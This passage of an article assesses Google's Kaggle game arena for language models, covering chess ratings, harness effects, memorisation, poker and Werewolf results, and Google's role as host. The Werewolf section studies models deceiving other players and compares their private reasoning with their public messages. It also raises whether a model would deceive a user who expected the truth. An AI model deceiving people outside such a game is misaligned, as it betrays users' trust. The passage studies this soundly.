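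The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of games, so if the gap stayed at 6.7 points, narrowing this interval enough to exclude zero would take around 90 times as many games. The order of second and third place in the November table is also uncertain, because 23 points separate Gemini 3.8 Flash from GPT-6 Astra and their intervals overlap widely. Gemini 4 Carbon's first place is more secure.

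### Linking the ratings to an outside scale

The arena's ratings are relative, so a score of 1648 there isn't comparable to a human rating of 1648. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues approximate the models' ratings on an outside scale by matching them against Stockfish at several reduced skill levels. Each level has a reference rating on the scale of CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists), a project that rates engines by playing them against one another. If a model beats one level and loses to the next, its rating should lie between the ratings of those two levels.

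They warn that this calibration is less reliable outside the range of the engine levels. A model that loses every game to the weakest level gets the same score whether it is slightly weaker than that level or far weaker. Even inside the range, a CCRL rating describes results between engines, and an engine playing below full strength may make different mistakes from a human or an LLM. These problems are a reason to treat Kaggle's "estimated human" rating of 1686 for o3 as a rough estimate.

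The independent website chessbenchllm provides a small check by having LLMs play engines with known ratings on Lichess, a free chess site. Some of these engines are versions of Maia, a neural network trained to play like humans of a particular level, which should make the comparison with people more natural. The baseline is a program that moves at random and has an assigned rating of 400.

In chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 2243 at its medium reasoning setting. The site converts this to about 2132 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which would make the model a strong club player. But the rating is based on only 13 games, and its interval runs from 2038 to 2449. At its high setting, the model is rated lower, at 2101, but with so few games the difference could easily be chance.

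## Does the evidence support testing AI with games?

At the launch, Google gave four reasons for testing AI models with games: games have clear results, they get harder as the opponents improve, a model can't win them by remembering answers, and playing them well takes general problem-solving ability. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Objective results

Google was comparing games with tests in which people read two models' answers and vote for the better one. Such votes are subjective, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add that judges tend to favour long or flattering answers. Checkmate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, since any correct chess program that replays the moves will give the same winner.

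Ratings are less objective than results because they depend on the harness as well as the model. When the arena's operators reran eight models under a revised harness in September 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's combined rating for the ten games rose from 46 to 147, which moved it from 21st to 13th among the 23 models in the earlier release.

Plomecka and colleagues don't say what changed, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the revision's effect. New opponents had also joined the list, which can shift any model's rating, and the ratings of the fifteen models with an unchanged setup moved by up to 27 points. If other causes added no more than 27 points to Opus 4.6's rating, the new harness accounts for at least 74 of the 101 points it gained. Grok 4.3 gained only 21 points, so its rise may have had nothing to do with the harness.

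The order of the models also changed between the two releases. Of the 253 pairs among all 23 models, 34 swapped places, but only 2 of the 105 pairs among the fifteen unchanged models did.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), an outside study, found a similar effect in chess by varying a known part of the harness, a list of the legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1819 with the list and 1616 without it, but those ratings come from 18 and 28 games, and their confidence intervals overlap. A separate test on 1,000 positions gives firmer evidence. GPT-4.1 chose a legal move about 98% of the time with the list and 72% without it, while o3 did so almost 100% of the time with it and 98% without. Since the list helps some models far more than others, adding or removing it can change which model ranks higher.

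### Difficulty that grows with the opponents

Two of the arena's ten games have known solutions, so a player who plays them perfectly can't find a stronger opponent, as a chess player usually can. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Victor Allis proved in 1988 that the first player can always win Connect Four, which the arena calls Four in a Row.

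These games can therefore saturate, meaning that the results no longer separate models once they play perfectly. Two perfect checkers players would draw every game. Two perfect Four in a Row players would each win when moving first, so they would tie any match in which they moved first equally often.

The leading models had not reached that point in November 2026. In Four in a Row, Gemini 4 Carbon led the second-placed model by 87 points, which gives it an expected score of 62% against that model. Two perfect players would each score 50%. In checkers, the top model led the second by 47 points, which gives it an expected score of 57%.

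Even a very simple solved game can separate stronger models from weaker ones for a while. In *Who is a Better Player* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025), twenty LLMs played tic-tac-toe, which always ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Each model played 19 games per tournament, and none averaged more than about four draws. A known solution only becomes a problem once models can play it, and Google plans to keep adding new games.

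Measuring models only against each other can hide progress, because no rating would change if every model improved by the same amount. To detect that progress, the arena needs opponents of fixed strength, such as the weakened versions of Stockfish that its researchers used for calibration.

### Memorisation and the varied openings

Liu and colleagues put the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷, far too many for a model to have memorised, though it can still memorise the common ones. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write in their introduction that the complexity of games "precludes rote memorization", but in an appendix they suggest that models make few illegal moves early in a game partly because they have memorised standard openings.

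Chess Opening, a version of the benchmark used to test the influence of openings, starts each game from one of twenty popular positions. The models finished in the same order as in ordinary chess, except that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro swapped first and second place. Only 10 points separated those two, well within the uncertainty. The original ranking therefore did not depend on the models' habit of playing the Sicilian Defence.

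The test does not settle how much the models rely on memory. It fixes only the first move by each side, after which the models can return to memorized lines. The twenty openings are also the most popular on Lichess, so training data probably contains many games that begin with them. A harder test would start from positions that people rarely reach, or shuffle the pieces on the back row, as in Chess960.

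The arena's less familiar games offer some evidence on this point. In Lines of Action, a player tries to join all of their pieces into one group, and a piece moves exactly as many squares as there are pieces on the line it moves along. Plomecka and colleagues asked fifteen researchers and enthusiasts to rate the ten games, and only three knew Lines of Action well enough to rate it. Models have presumably seen far fewer records of it than of chess, yet the models' ratings still range from 0 to 1274. Gemini 4 Carbon leads there as well, and memorised games are unlikely to explain much of its lead.

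Deliberate training is harder to rule out than accidental memorisation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model near the bottom of their table, on chess discussions, recorded games and feedback from Stockfish. Its rating rose from 1335 to 1776, close to the 1819 of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both models given the legal moves. A company could do the same before entering the arena, and a high chess rating would then be little evidence of the model's other abilities.

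### General strategic ability

Google's boldest premise was that success at games indicates general problem-solving ability. If so, a model that does well at one game should tend to do well at others. Kaggle could begin to test this in February 2026, when it added poker and Werewolf to the arena.

The poker benchmark uses two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Each player has two private cards, shares five others with the opponent, and bets on who has the better hand. To reduce the effect of luck, the software deals each series of 100 hands twice, swapping the players' seats and cards the second time. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands. The score is the number of big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) that a model wins per 100 hands.

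Werewolf has eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. The werewolves know each other and choose a victim each night. The rest are villagers, including a Seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player. By day, the survivors talk and vote on whom to expel. The villagers win by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many werewolves as villagers.

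Some of the models finished in very different places:

| Model | Chess (11 models) | Poker (10 models) | Werewolf (8 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1st | 8th | 1st |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2nd | 6th | 2nd |
| GPT-5.2 | 4th | 1st | 3rd |
| Grok 4 | 5th | 3rd | 7th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8th | 4th | 4th |

GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands at poker, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15. Gemini played too cautiously. When it had posted the big blind and the opponent raised, it folded 44% of its hands, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Some later Gemini models were also stronger at chess than at poker. In November 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked sixth of 39 at chess and last of 28 at poker.

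By then, the arena's combined ranking covered ten games. Besides chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Lines of Action and poker, these were:

- Dots and Boxes, the pencil-and-paper game of completing squares
- Dark Hex, in which players connect two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's pieces
- Bargaining, in which two models divide a set of items
- Word Association, a team game similar to Codenames
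- Coin Game, in which teammates collect coins without being able to communicate

Werewolf is not part of this ranking.

Poker and chess are different enough that uneven results are no great surprise. A comparison between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more awkward for Google's premise, because the split runs through games that look alike:

| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | GPT-5.6 Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
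| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

In the first four kinds of game, Opus 5 won 54 games, lost 13 and drew one, and then lost all eight games of chess. Eight games is a small sample, but GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked higher in the full chess table, at 13th to Opus 5's 26th. Their rating gap gives GPT-5.6 Sol an expected score of about 93% against Opus 5.

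The results may partly reflect how much each model reasons about a given game at its default settings, as well as how well it reasons. In the four games where Opus 5 came out ahead, it produced between 1.7 and 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as its opponent. The two produced almost equal amounts in chess, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced about twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining.

Plomecka and colleagues respond to such differences with skill profiles. Their fifteen raters scored each game from 0 to 5 on six abilities: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, handling uncertainty, understanding other players, and language. For each ability, the software averages a model's results across the games, weighted by these ratings, so a model that wins at games rated high on planning gets a high planning score.

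The profiles summarise the results but don't explain them very well. The raters gave chess and checkers similar scores on all six abilities, so the profiles can't explain why one model ranks sixth at checkers and 26th at chess. They can also hide failures. Gemini 4 Carbon scores at or near the top on every ability, yet it finished last of 39 at Dots and Boxes, which the raters thought required a lot of planning and tactics. It generated more than twice as much text per turn there as any other model, so the cause could be a technical problem, such as replies that ran too long. Plomecka and colleagues do not discuss it.

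The paper also combines the ten games into one leaderboard, giving each game equal weight. This method assumes that each model has a single strength that applies to every game, which the paper lists as a limitation. The combined leaderboard loses a lot of detail. On average, two models are 235 points apart in an individual game but only 92 points apart on the combined scale, because their advantages in different games partly cancel out.

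Still, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra remain the top four in the combined ranking if any single game is removed. A broad ability seems to help across these games, but five of the ten are two-player board games with no hidden information, so weighting all ten equally favours models that are good at that type of game.

Neither of the project's papers tests whether a high game rating predicts better work in science or business, the fields Google mentioned at launch. The best evidence that skill at games extends to other work comes from Liu and colleagues, whose chess-trained model also improved on tests of coding, mathematics and logic. The result is promising, but it concerns one small model, and it shows that chess training can help with other tasks, not that chess ratings predict performance on them.

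### Two independent studies

Liu et al. and Zhou et al. both had LLMs play chess against one another in 2025, but they designed their studies quite differently. Liu's team, from Nanjing University, Baidu and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, tested 13 models in more than 800 games. In one mode, a model had to answer without written reasoning, and in another it received only the moves so far and had to work out the position. The team also included a program that moved at random and Maia-1100, which plays at about the level of an average Lichess user, as opponents.

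No LLM beat Maia-1100, and several rated below the random player, mostly because they forfeited games with illegal or unreadable moves. The best LLM was o3, which also won the exhibition. On a set of chess puzzles, o3 solved 56%, Maia-1100 solved 75%, and no other LLM solved more than 14%. These results are for 2025 models, and the stronger chess models of late 2026 play much better.

Zhou's team, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, instead tested 20 models across five games: chess, tic-tac-toe, Gomoku (five in a row), Reversi and a game whose rules the two players negotiated beforehand. Each pair played each game three times, for a total of 2,850 matches. Gemini 1.5 Flash came first at tic-tac-toe, DeepSeek V3 at Gomoku and Gemini 2.0 Flash at Reversi. This supports the arena's finding that skill at one game is a poor guide to skill at another.

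Most of the chess games in Zhou's study were draws, often because the players repeated the same positions. Liu's team had also had this problem and reduced it by including the last ten moves in the prompt. A detail of the harness can therefore affect how often games have a winner.

Zhou and colleagues also found many loops outside chess, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. A single strength rating can't represent a loop. But each pair played only three games, and chance alone will produce loops among players of similar strength. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues showed this with Werewolf, where random samples of 1,000 games contained about two loops on average and the full set of 31,472 games contained none. So Zhou's loops are weak evidence against using a single rating within one game. The differences between games are a much better reason to doubt a single rating for all of them.

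### Deception in Werewolf

Google presents Werewolf as a safe way to study deception, since researchers can see how well a model lies and detects lies without anyone being harmed. This is a fair description of the game, because a werewolf can fool only other AI models. The harness also collects each model's private reasoning separately from its public messages, so researchers can compare what a model wrote about its plans with what it told the other players.

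The results are hard to interpret because the prompt assigns the model a role and tells it to put its team's victory first. A werewolf that admits to being one will lose, so deception is part of the task, as bluffing is in poker. A high score in Werewolf shows that a model can deceive when a game calls for it, but not whether it would deceive a user who expected the truth, which matters at least as much for safety.

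Werewolf measures lie detection less well than deception. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried scoring how accurately players identified the werewolves, but every model scored about 0.65. They explain that players tend to vote with the group to avoid suspicion, so a vote may not show which players a model has identified as werewolves. The official rating is based on wins in each role, which also depend on persuasion and teammates' play. These measures give little support to Google's hope that the benchmark will help build agents that guard against manipulation.

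### Google as host and competitor

The arena is independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but not of Google, which called it "independent" in February 2026. Google owns Kaggle, and its staff choose the games, write the prompts and decide how to score the results. In November 2026, Google's models led seven of the ten games, including chess, and took the top two places in the combined ranking.

Google probably has not rigged the contest. Outsiders can check the rankings against the public code and game records, and Google has published many results that it presumably did not want. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition, GPT-5.2 won the first poker benchmark, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 led Dots and Boxes while Google's best model came last.

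Unintended bias is a more realistic concern, and open code does less to prevent it. In Werewolf, for example, the standard rules favoured the villagers, who won 73% of trial games, so the designers adjusted the rules until the figure fell to 57%. Gemini 3 Pro played every role in these trials and later topped the Werewolf leaderboard. This doesn't show that the rules suit Gemini, but using several companies' models would have been a better way to balance the game.

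Of the eight models rerun with the revised harness, Anthropic's five gained between 54 and 101 points, while Google's two gained 40 and 57. The old setup had apparently held back a competitor's models more than Google's own. To their credit, the operators corrected this and published both sets of ratings. But outsiders can't judge whether similar problems still affect other models without knowing what was wrong.

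The two independent studies can't settle the question because both predate the Gemini models that now lead. The most useful check would be a test of the current models by a group outside Google, using its own harness. The cost would be manageable at least for chess, since the games used for the November table cost about $73,000.
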